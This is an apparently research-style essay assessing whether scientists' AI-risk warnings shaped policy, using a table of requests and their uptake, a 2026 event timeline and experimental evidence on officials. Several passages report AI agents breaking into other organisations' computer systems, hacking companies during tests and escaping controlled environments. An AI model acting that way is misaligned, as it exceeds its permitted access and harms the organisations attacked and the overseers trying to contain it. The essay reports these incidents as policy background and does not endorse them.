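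| Power to halt development | Partial (AI Act, Article 93) | High | Divided |
| If-then commitments | Full (SB 53) | Low | Yes |
| Access for outside auditors | Partial (AI Act, Article 92) | High | No |
| Red lines agreement by the end of 2026 | None | High, if enforced | Divided |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | None (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 in committee) | High | No |

The entries for company support need some explanation. Anthropic backed SB 53 when the bill already included its duties on incidents and whistleblowers. Sam Altman asked in 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful systems, so he presumably accepted registration too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, but their signatures don't commit their employers. Some AI company employees also endorsed the Sanders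 bill, and one of them said he wasn't speaking for Google DeepMind.

Requests were taken up more often when companies supported them. Of the six requests with at least some company support, five were taken up in full or in part. Of the five without it, two were taken up, both only in part. This gives some support to the view that scientists' statements succeed only where interests already agree. If scientists' authority drove uptake, requests should succeed at similar rates whatever companies want.

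That difference could be due to chance. Seven of the 11 requests got some uptake. If companies' views made no difference and the seven were distributed at random, there would be about a 20 per cent chance that five or more of them were among the six requests companies supported.

Cost fits the results better. Three of the four cheap requests got full uptake, and none of the seven expensive ones did. The probability of that happening by chance is about 2 per cent, though this would be stronger evidence if someone who didn't know the results had rated the costs. Cost and company support are also hard to separate, since companies rarely fight a rule that costs them little. The table has no cheap request that all the companies opposed, but it has two expensive ones with some company support, the power to halt development and the red lines agreement. Neither has got very far.

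American politics in 2026 is a clearer exception to the second prediction. In September, the Los Angeles Times reported that Trump was resisting calls for more oversight from Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. If company support were enough, three of the most powerful people in the industry should have had more success. Trump told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Some company heads did agree with him. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. So "what companies want" depends on which companies one asks, and when. A pause proposed in 2026 would count as "divided", unlike the one proposed in 2023.

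### Why the comparison can't settle the question

The table is strong evidence that scientists' authority is not enough by itself. The same 25 people asked for incident reports and for a third of research budgets, and only the request for incident reports was taken up.

The table can't show how much the scientists' authority added, because every request in it came with scientists' names attached. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists' backing doubles any request's chance of being adopted, from 40 to 80 per cent for requests that are easy to grant and from 5 to 10 per cent for those that are hard to grant. Easy requests would mostly succeed and hard ones mostly fail, much as in the table, yet half of all the successes would be due to the scientists. Measuring the scientists' effect would take a second table, coded by the same rules, of similar requests that trade unions or consumer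 groups made without any eminent scientists.

Scientists could also have influenced policy by persuading the companies. If Hinton's warnings led people at Google or OpenAI to drop their objections to a rule, the table would list it as one that companies supported. To detect this, a researcher would need to know what each company thought before the scientists spoke, and companies seldom publish that.

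With only 11 requests, changing one debatable entry can make the result statistically significant by the usual test. Pachocki and Clinton signed the red lines call as individuals, so someone could reasonably change that entry from "divided" to "no". All five supported requests would then have had some uptake, compared with two of the other six, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance would fall from 20 per cent to under 5 per cent.

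The requests aren't independent cases either. Five of the seven with some uptake got it at least partly through the AI Act, so a single negotiation in Brussels accounts for much of the pattern.

The scientists also chose their requests with politics in mind. Bengio and colleagues wanted measures that were "politically feasible despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines", and argued that safety cases were viable for that reason. The red lines campaigners call their proposal the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. Someone who picks requests that look likely to succeed will have a good success rate without influencing anybody. The red lines campaign shows that scientists can misjudge what is feasible, which weakens this selection effect but doesn't remove it.

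### Can a bold request help a milder one?

Supporters of the pause and the ban could argue that the table understates the influence of these proposals. A duty to report incidents looks moderate next to a demand to stop training models, so a nervous legislator can vote for it as the sensible alternative. On this view, the pause letter helped some of the other recommendations succeed even though its own demand was not met.

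Something like this does happen between individuals. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that people were more likely to agree to a small favour if they had just refused a large one. But the effect disappeared when a different person asked for the small favour. Here too, the people who asked for a pause were mostly not the people who later asked for incident reports.

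A bold request can also backfire. An opponent of incident reporting can call it the first step towards a ban, and that argument is more persuasive once somebody has introduced a bill with 20-year prison sentences. Stuart Russell, who signed the pause letter, has described progress in the opposite order, with mild measures preparing the way for strong ones. After the New Delhi summit, he told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today, that countries should build on their voluntary commitments to develop binding ones.

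Almost any outcome fits the argument that bold requests help mild measures pass. If the bold measure passes, it succeeded, and if only a mild one passes, the bold one must have helped. Better evidence would be an official who opposed a mild measure before the bold request, supported it afterwards and gave the bold request as her reason, preferably in a note not meant for publication. Comparing legislatures would help less, because even if mild bills do better where someone has proposed a ban, the cause could be public worry, which leads people to propose bans and also helps mild bills.

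The Sanders bill can't have made California's reporting duties look moderate, because SB 53, which created them, became law a year earlier, in September 2025. The superintelligence statement was also too late if it came out in October. The pause letter came early enough, but California's own failed bill, SB 1047, is much more likely to have had that effect.

The Sanders bill allows a fairer test of the argument, because its effects, if any, are still to come. Congress also has milder bills before it, including the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme, which had been waiting for a year when Sanders introduced his bill. If members who had ignored that programme begin to support it and say they prefer testing to a ban, the argument will have some evidence behind it. The early signs are not especially encouraging. When ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed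 up the pending oversight bills, they cited AI agents escaping from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov.

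## Can a statement's effect be separated from that of the incidents around it?

The ten House members cited escaping AI agents, though they could have cited scientists instead. Between July and December, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and researchers and executives published at least five prominent warnings. Governments also acted several times in those months, and the incidents explain most of those actions at least as well as the warnings do.

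### Six months in order

The July dates in this table come from *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The June order comes from Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly summary of Washington policy.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security | Officials |
| 14 July | The White House launches Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws | Officials |
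| 16 July | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, discloses an intrusion | Incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that one of its agents was responsible | Incident |
| 21 and 23 July | Members of Congress introduce one bill on testing models and another on shutting them down | Officials |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Warning |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models hacked three companies during tests | Incident |
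| 3 September | Five state lawmakers ask AI companies to agree on a slower pace | Officials |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, publishes an essay calling for a global slowdown | Warning |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue with China | Officials |
| 28 September | Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others publish a paper on AI that automates AI research | Warning |
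| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | Officials |
| October | 406 signatories ask for an international body to record incidents | Warning |
| 22 November | Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, publishes an essay on losing control of AI | Warning |
| 30 November | British prime minister Andy Burnham makes control of AI his main goal for the G20 | Officials |

Work on some of the policy began before either the letter or the incidents. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Trump's adviser David Sacks persuaded him in May to scrap an order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, then urged him to sign a slimmer version, presumably the June order. Bessent was worried about AI-led attacks on banks.

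Lau and colleagues also cite a Bloomberg report of 17 July that the administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models. The report came a day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and four days before OpenAI took responsibility, so the idea almost certainly predates the incident, and it definitely predates the letter.

By then the models themselves were frightening people. ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* traces the recent panic about hacking to Anthropic's release and withdrawal of its Mythos model. The models' abilities are therefore a third possible cause of policy change, and they could have alarmed officials and researchers independently.

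The week from 21 to 28 July is the most useful part of the sequence because the public knew about OpenAI's agent but had not seen the letter. Senator Mark Warner introduced his testing bill on the day OpenAI took responsibility. Two days later, representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The letter's publication can't have caused either bill. The incident probably didn't supply much of Warner's text either, because a testing framework takes longer than an afternoon to draft, but it may have affected the date.

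The next official text in the table came 37 days after the letter. Congress was in recess for most of August, so the gap proves little.

The letter also depended partly on the incidents. Finance.ua's *Понад 1000 співробітників OpenAI, Anthropic, Google і Meta закликали США уповільнити розвиток* presents the Hugging Face break-in as background to the letter, although the signatories' main subject was AI that automates AI research. More than a thousand employees of rival companies are unlikely to have agreed on a text in one week, so the organisers had probably started earlier. But the news may have hurried them or brought in signatures, in which case the letter would have been weaker without the incidents.

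The incidents may also have depended on scientists' statements. The agents escaped during tests of their hacking abilities, and researchers such as Bengio had been asking companies to test for dangerous abilities since 2023. Without those requests, companies might have run fewer tests in which an agent could escape.

### Employees, executives and professors

"Pacing the Frontier" was both a scientists' letter and an appeal from inside the AI industry. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, describe its signatories as more than 1,300 computer scientists, while Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) presents it as coming from people in the industry. The names Finance.ua lists include Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI and Clark and Chris Olah of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to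 support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress, arguing that no company or country could slow down alone.

A more mixed group wrote the paper of 28 September. According to RMF24's *Na taką samodzielność AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają*, Hinton and Bengio wrote it with Pachocki, Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dawn Song, now a vice president at Meta, and all signed in their own names. Pachocki and Clark had also signed the July letter, so the two texts aren't independent expressions of concern.

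The October letter is probably the closest of the five to a statement by independent scientists, and it came after the accord. Arab48 (2026) reports that its 406 signatories, from 34 countries, included Hinton, Bengio and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and to collect mandatory reports of failures. By then, the US and China had agreed on a channel for warning each other about incidents, and Canada's AI minister and his G7 counterparts had discussed a board to assess models. Governments therefore had these ideas before the letter, though it may still help put them into practice.

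None of the three warnings published between the first disclosure and the accord came from independent academics alone. If they influenced officials, some of the credit belongs to people whose employers have much to gain or lose from regulation. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* raises the question of what the companies stand to gain from such warnings. A slowdown that also binds every competitor may suit a company quite well, even though an employee who asks for one seems to be speaking against the company's interest.

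Officials rarely named any of these texts. The clearest exception is Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that she reposted the essay by Wang, a Meta executive, and asked how many more warnings from leading scientists and engineers Congress needed. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

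Burnham named experts too, but they worked for his government. He told a parliamentary committee that Britain's AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (Associated Press, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). The institute's two directors had stated this view in a letter, which Downing Street published the same day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham could rely on that advice because earlier governments had built the institute, whose origins predate the extinction statement.

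### What the state lawmakers relied on

In September, five state lawmakers who had all sponsored AI safety laws in California, New York or Illinois asked the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They began with the incidents, which they called "alarming" and "a warning shot to us all", and didn't name a scientist, a letter or a paper. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, also presents the statement as a response to recent events, namely new reports about OpenAI's agents and the company's unveiling of a more capable model.

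The lawmakers' choice of words suggests another source. They wrote that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Most people would say "slow down AI", but the letter published five weeks earlier used "pace" this way in its title. This is quite strong evidence that the letter affected the wording of the lawmakers' request, though they could have picked up the phrase from the news or from company staff. Amodei also used it in the title of his essay, but he published the essay nine days after the lawmakers' statement.

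The letter's signatories had asked the US government to act, but Bores and colleagues asked the companies instead, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

It is harder to tell whether they also relied on older warnings. Gounardes and Bores cited scientists to defend their bill in 2025 but apparently saw no need to a year later. Perhaps the incidents had replaced the scientists as their best argument. Or perhaps they had absorbed the scientists' view so fully that they no longer thought to cite it, which would be conceptual use in Weiss's sense. Calling a break-in a "warning shot" implies that something worse may follow, which they described as models "going rogue", much as the scientists do. But "warning shot" is also an ordinary phrase, and these five had been worried for years.

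### What the White House and Beijing gave as reasons

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page Washington accord. In the quoted passages, the signatories give a more general reason for the accord, which is that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds public trust. The passages don't mention a letter, a scientist or a particular incident.

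The first of its four "layers of controls and audits" nevertheless reflects the incidents. Companies are to monitor their models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The drafters probably wouldn't have singled out hacking if no company's models had recently done it. The other layers are an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. American listed companies use much the same arrangements for their accounts, so the drafters could have taken the design from corporate practice.

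Reporters disagreed about what led to the accord. Republic World wrote that it followed suggestions from technology executives to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called it Washington's response to a run of safety failures. The accord's text fits Basu's account better, because it does not slow anything down. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt the four layers.

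Martin found firmer wording in one passage, where the companies promise that they "will meet regularly" to set safety standards. Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust rules so that AI companies could cooperate on safety, and Trump's signature could be read as a hint that he agreed. That would mean an executive's essay had a small effect on the content. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly already in talks.

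The paper of 28 September came out the day before the accord was signed, too late to have shaped it unless officials saw an earlier draft of the paper. It urged governments to find out quickly how far companies had automated their own research, and the quoted text of the accord doesn't mention this.

The dialogue with China had a more specific purpose. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces nearly identical announcements from the two governments, which promise talks on risks and benefits and a channel for "incidents". According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent later said that each side could promptly warn the other of serious incidents and that the talks should help to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Chinese and Western scientists had been asking for this kind of cooperation since 2023. But an official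 who had just read about agents breaking into foreign companies hardly needed scientists to suggest a hotline, since nuclear powers have used them for decades.

Trump himself showed little sign of being persuaded. About two weeks before the announcement, a reporter asked whether he worried that AI could cause human extinction. "No, I don't have any", he said, according to Sanger and Volz. When he brought up Xi Jinping's coming visit, he talked about the state dinner. Bessent's concern about banks predates both the incidents and the letter, and seems a more likely source of the dialogue than any warning published that summer.

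### Why warnings and incidents might need each other

The incidents of 2026 have no agreed meaning, so even if they prompted changes in policy, earlier warnings may have influenced how officials interpreted them. Yann LeCun, who did not sign the October letter, sees the break-ins as mainly engineering failures and not as evidence of existential risk, according to Arab48. Even Walsh, who did sign, said that basic precautions could have prevented some of them. An official who agreed with LeCun would order better security, while one who had spent three years hearing about loss of control might see the same break-in as an early sign of it and consider slowing development.

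Under this *interaction hypothesis*, earlier warnings affected how officials understood the incidents, and neither the warnings nor the incidents would have been enough to change policy alone. In Mackie's terms, each was a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions. The hypothesis mainly concerns the warnings of 2023 to 2025, because officials were already interpreting the news when the 2026 warnings arrived.

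John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of how events and ideas combine in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three "streams" that run largely independently. The *problem stream* contains the conditions that officials have come to think they should act on. The *policy stream* contains proposals, which specialists refine for years while they wait for a suitable problem. The *politics stream* includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. When the three come together, a *policy window* opens, usually for a short time, and somebody with a proposal ready can attach it to the problem. Kingdon also thought that a disaster seldom puts a subject on the agenda by itself, but tends to do so when it reinforces an existing worry.

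Warner's bill fits this account well, since it had evidently been prepared before there was an occasion for it. Lieu fits it even better. He had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and two days after OpenAI's disclosure he had a bill ready on shutting down dangerous models. The politics stream explains why the White House did less. Officials there met almost daily to discuss guardrails, according to Hindustan Times, but Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk spoke to Trump and stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator.

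However, Kingdon's account can explain almost any outcome, because a researcher can decide afterwards that the window was open if a bill passed and shut if it failed. To test the account, the researcher would have to say in advance what counts as an open window.

The interaction hypothesis has a worse problem, which we can illustrate with invented probabilities that a government takes serious new action on the control of AI.

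| Situation | If both causes were needed | If incidents were enough |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings, no incidents | 5% | 5% |
| Warnings only | 15% | 15% |
| Incidents only | 15% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

If both causes were needed, removing the warnings lowers the chance from 60 to 15 per cent. If incidents were enough, removing the warnings changes nothing. The two columns differ only in the third row, where incidents occur without warnings, and that hasn't happened. Governments had warnings without comparable incidents until the summer of 2026, and then they had both. Under either theory, we would expect sharper action after July.

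### What would count against the hypothesis

The closest substitute for the missing row is a government that had heard the warnings and ignored them. If such governments responded to the incidents the same way as governments that had listened, the warnings would look unnecessary.

Trump's administration is the obvious candidate, because it had revoked Biden's order and rejected global governance of AI, but it still signed an accord on safety and opened talks with China. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a government had a 30 per cent chance of going this far if both causes were needed, and a 60 per cent chance if incidents were enough. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, which would lower the probability that both causes were needed from 50 to 33 per cent.

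I wouldn't lower it much further, for two reasons. First, Trump dismissed the warnings, but some of his staff may not have. White House officials regularly spoke by phone with Sam Altman and executives at Anthropic, who could have told them what the break-ins might mean. Second, Trump's response was quite different in kind from that of lawmakers who had taken the warnings seriously, which is roughly what the hypothesis predicts. Those lawmakers wanted companies to slow down together, while Trump asked companies to police themselves.

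Party politics also predicts it. All five state lawmakers are Democrats, and Democrats were already more willing to regulate. A better comparison would stay within one party. A researcher could find Republican members of Congress who had expressed concern about losing control of AI before July 2026, match them with Republican colleagues who had the same general record on regulation but had never mentioned the subject, and compare how many in each group supported new bills afterwards. Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, would be worth examining. If support was equal in the two groups, the incidents alone were probably enough to produce it.

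Britain provides some evidence on both sides. Its government had paid more attention to the warnings than most, so under the hypothesis it should have reacted strongly to the incidents. But in mid-September it declined to support a ban on superintelligence requested by more than 70 members of parliament and peers (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ten weeks later Burnham was talking about a "tipping point". The institute's letter may have prompted this, but he also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools to disrupt the government department that pays benefits. And he may not have changed his mind, since someone can oppose a ban and still want guardrails.

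Officials' private words might be better evidence than their public acts. If the notes of the White House meetings mention only hackers, banks and China, the scientists' warnings did little to shape the response. If somebody who had dismissed those warnings wrote in August that the scientists had been right about control, that would strongly support the hypothesis. Such notes may stay closed for a long time. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that even the safety measures being discussed with the companies that August were secret.

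A more public test will come at a summit in November 2027, where Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI. These countries have all seen the same incidents, but some were much more active than others in the earlier summits and scientific reports. If the less active ones support binding controls just as readily, it will be difficult to argue that the scientists' earlier work was needed to win support.

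## Does expert advice change officials' minds when this is tested?

Experiments can show whether officials in general act on what experts tell them, though they can't explain a particular past decision. If researchers randomly choose which officials receive the advice, any clear difference between the two groups afterwards is probably due to the advice.

### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the most useful experiment of this kind, though it was about tax reminders rather than AI. The researchers studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a national convention in 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payments, and the mayors took home a short written summary.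 The other 937 mayors were not invited. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

About 32 per cent of the uninvited group used reminders. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended the session, and they tended to be younger and better educated, so comparing them with everyone else would have been misleading. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, and found that the invitation raised the use of reminders by about 4 percentage points. After scaling up that difference to allow for the mayors who stayed away, the researchers estimated that attending the session raised the use of reminders by 10.3 points.

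The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect of attending could plausibly be anything from zero to about 21 points, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect is more believable because officials' beliefs changed too. Where mayors attended, officials' estimates of the letters' effect were about 20 per cent closer to the figure from the trials. This held even for tax officials, who presumably heard about the trials from their mayors.

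Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked just as well. Whether it would have is the main question for anyone interested in consensus statements, because the extinction statement is a signed recommendation. The experiment didn't test this, since no group of mayors received only a recommendation.

In a second experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores where they lived. They could then learn the result of a real trial. Those who learned it moved their guesses, on average, about a third of the way towards the result, though roughly a quarter didn't change theirs at all. The officials didn't generally dismiss results that contradicted them, but they paid less attention to sample size than they should have. One study was 11 times as large as another, but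 relative to their own guesses they gave it less than twice the weight.

### Why cities ignore their own trials

Governments may make little use of evidence even when they helped to collect it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019. With help from behavioural scientists, city departments had tested letters and emails meant to get people to pay a fine on time, for example, or apply for a job with the police. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested version in only 27 per cent of cases.

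The results of the trials made little difference to what cities adopted. Cities adopted 30 per cent of the versions that had clearly worked and 25 per cent of those that had seemed to do harm. Whether a city had already been sending a similar letter before the trial mattered much more. Cities kept the new version 67 per cent of the time if they had, and 12 per cent of the time if the letter was new. The gap was 55 percentage points, but the academics and practitioners whom DellaVigna and colleagues asked to predict it expected 11.

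This comparison is weaker than an experiment, because nobody assigned existing letters to cities at random. But the gap was just as large between letters from the same city, so it isn't just that some cities are better run. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia. Rewording a letter that already goes out every month is easy, while a new letter needs somebody to take charge of it. Asked what would help, city employees ranked priority from their leaders at the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

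If legislatures work at all like city departments, expert advice is most likely to change policy when there is already a bill to amend. That would fit the AI Act and SB 53, which were both under way when the experts' advice arrived. Proposals for a pause or a treaty on red lines had no existing measure to amend. But they also demanded more, so it is hard to tell whether they were held back by the lack of an existing measure or by how much they demanded.

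### Emails to state legislators

One field experiment was about AI policy. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some offices received expert information, some a story, and a control group only background on the think tank. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

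Expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control group, and stories increased it by 34 per cent. Engagement meant clicking on the fact sheet or story, or signing up for or attending a webinar, according to the researchers' account on The Living Library. These are relative increases, so if 10 per cent of the control group had engaged (an invented figure), expert information would have raised that to just under 13 per cent. The person clicking may have been an assistant rather than the legislator. The experiment supports the claim that experts can get AI onto a legislator's agenda, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a position.

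Other experiments have measured positions, though on other subjects. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave local and state policymakers expert evidence in a survey. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, report that his respondents changed their views in response, whatever their party, and that his results are almost perfectly reproducible. A more recent experiment with local officials also found that strong evidence can shift attitudes, according to Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*

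Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, came closer to measuring what legislators do. He gave state legislators briefings on pending bills, and the briefings made them more likely to cosponsor those bills. Grossmann interviewed him about the work in *When policymakers follow informed expertise* and suggested that legislators may be doing their best with limited knowledge and too little time. If so, a trusted adviser can influence them simply by saving them work. A one-sentence warning saves them very little, because they still have to work out what to do about it.

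### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys also provide direct evidence that local American officials became more worried about AI during the relevant period. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
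|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points, which is far too much to be sampling error. The two surveys reached different people, but the mix of parties doesn't explain the rise either, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans, who are less keen on regulation.

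It is hard to tell what does explain the rise in support. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter all appeared between the two surveys, along with a great deal of press coverage. The extinction statement came out on 30 May 2023, while officials were still answering the second survey, so some replied before it existed. Support would probably still have risen without the pause letter, but nobody can say by how much, because there was no group of officials who had heard about ChatGPT but not the letter. Asking officials whether they remembered the letter wouldn't solve this, since those who did would mostly be those who already followed AI.

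Officials' answers on specific harms are weak evidence against the pause letter having influenced them. The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs, so if it had persuaded officials, we would expect more of them to predict misinformation and unemployment in 2023. Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in officials' views on any specific effect of AI or any specific policy. Officials seem to have become gloomier in general and keener on regulation, without expecting any particular harm more than before. But each official answered only some of these questions, so the survey could have missed modest changes.

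Because the second survey was under way when the extinction statement came out on 30 May, researchers could compare officials who answered in the days before it with those who answered just after. ChatGPT and the pause letter had come out well before either group answered, so a sudden jump would point to the extinction statement. With about 250 people in each group, however, researchers could reliably detect only a jump of about 11 points or more, and people who answer a survey promptly may differ from those who need reminding.

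### Experiments with warnings about AI

A cleaner test would show a warning to some people and not to others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports such a test with 111 AI specialists. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Each specialist read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated nine statements about AI risk before and after. Three of the texts were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, who signed the pause letter. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. With about 28 readers per text, the test could detect only large shifts in opinion. The participants were also people officials would ask for advice, not officials.

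Field's survey tells us more about what an honest warning would have to include. Before the reading, 77 per cent of the specialists agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. An organiser could quote the first figure while an opponent quoted the second. Only about a tenth of those Field contacted replied, so neither figure is a good measure of the views of specialists as a whole.

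Hatz and colleagues included a small experiment in their survey of officials, though it didn't involve experts. They asked half the respondents to think about children born in their community who might still be alive in 2100, then asked everyone about AI's long-term effects. The prompt made no significant difference. A one-sentence prompt is a weak treatment, but a one-sentence statement on a website is also weak unless most of its influence comes from its signatories. No published experiment seems to have tested this by showing officials an AI consensus statement with and without the signatories' names.

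The closest thing to a test of the extinction statement's wording is a survey of people at a book talk. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 present, who completed surveys both before and after the talk. Their average estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

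There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. In a 2023 national poll, 70 per cent of voters agreed with the same sentence, but in a 2024 survey only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also feel they ought to agree with him.

The reported likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 is strong evidence that risk estimates rose. It compares the hypothesis that people were more likely to shift up than down with the hypothesis that both were equally likely. It doesn't help to decide whether people were persuaded or were being polite, because either would produce a rise, and the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is close to 1.

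Of the 15 people in the Harvard groups who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Schiff and Schiff similarly found that legislators engaged more in states with less experience of AI policy. If newcomers are easiest to influence, the warnings of 2023 came at a good time, since 52 per cent of the local officials in Hatz's survey felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. However, the Harvard groups were tiny, and legislators who clicked on an email did not necessarily change their minds.

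### From tax letters to AI laws

The Brazilian experiment probably overstates what scientists can achieve with AI policy. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, simple and not obviously controversial. A mayor can order them without asking anyone, and no industry will lobby against them. The evidence was also unusually good, because researchers had tested the letters on real taxpayers and could tell the mayors roughly how much more money to expect. No one can measure the risk of human extinction in a trial, and experts disagree about how likely extinction is. The experiment's favorable conditions produced an effect of about 10 points among mayors who gave up 45 minutes, so a letter about a contested risk would probably do less for a law that companies oppose.

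A consensus statement might also do more than these experiments suggest. They measure how an official responds to learning something privately, whereas the Center for AI Safety hoped to create common knowledge. An experiment that compares individual officials can't detect that, because publicity reaches the treatment and control groups alike.

Either way, officials can change their opinions without changing the law. In 2023, while support for regulation was rising among local officials, state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI and enacted 14, according to figures that Hatz and colleagues cite. Some of those bills may have deserved to fail, but even a warning that persuaded a legislator to write a bill would usually not have produced a law.

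### A feasible test on state legislators

State legislators would be good subjects for a better experiment because there are more than 7,000 of them, many deal with AI bills, and their decisions are public. CivicPulse, the non-profit that ran the survey for Hatz and colleagues, has contact details for officials in about 98 per cent of the relevant districts and local governments, according to Lee's appendix.

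The researchers would choose states with a pending AI safety bill that members can still cosponsor, and divide 3,600 legislators at random into three equal groups:

| Group | What each legislator receives |
|---|---|
| Comparison | A neutral one-page summary of the bill |
| Unsigned warning | The same summary, with a short statement on AI risk |
| Signed warning | The same summary and statement, with the names of the scientists who signed it |

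The main outcome would be whether the legislator cosponsors the bill within 90 days. Official records would show this for everyone, whereas the interviewers in Brazil reached only 81 per cent of municipalities. Votes, amendments and a short survey on AI risk could be secondary outcomes. If 10 per cent of the comparison group cosponsored the bill, a study with groups of 1,200 would have a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 14 per cent. An invitation in Brazil had an effect of about that size, but many legislators would ignore an email, so the researchers should deliver the material in person where they can. Finding enough suitable bills might take two legislative sessions.

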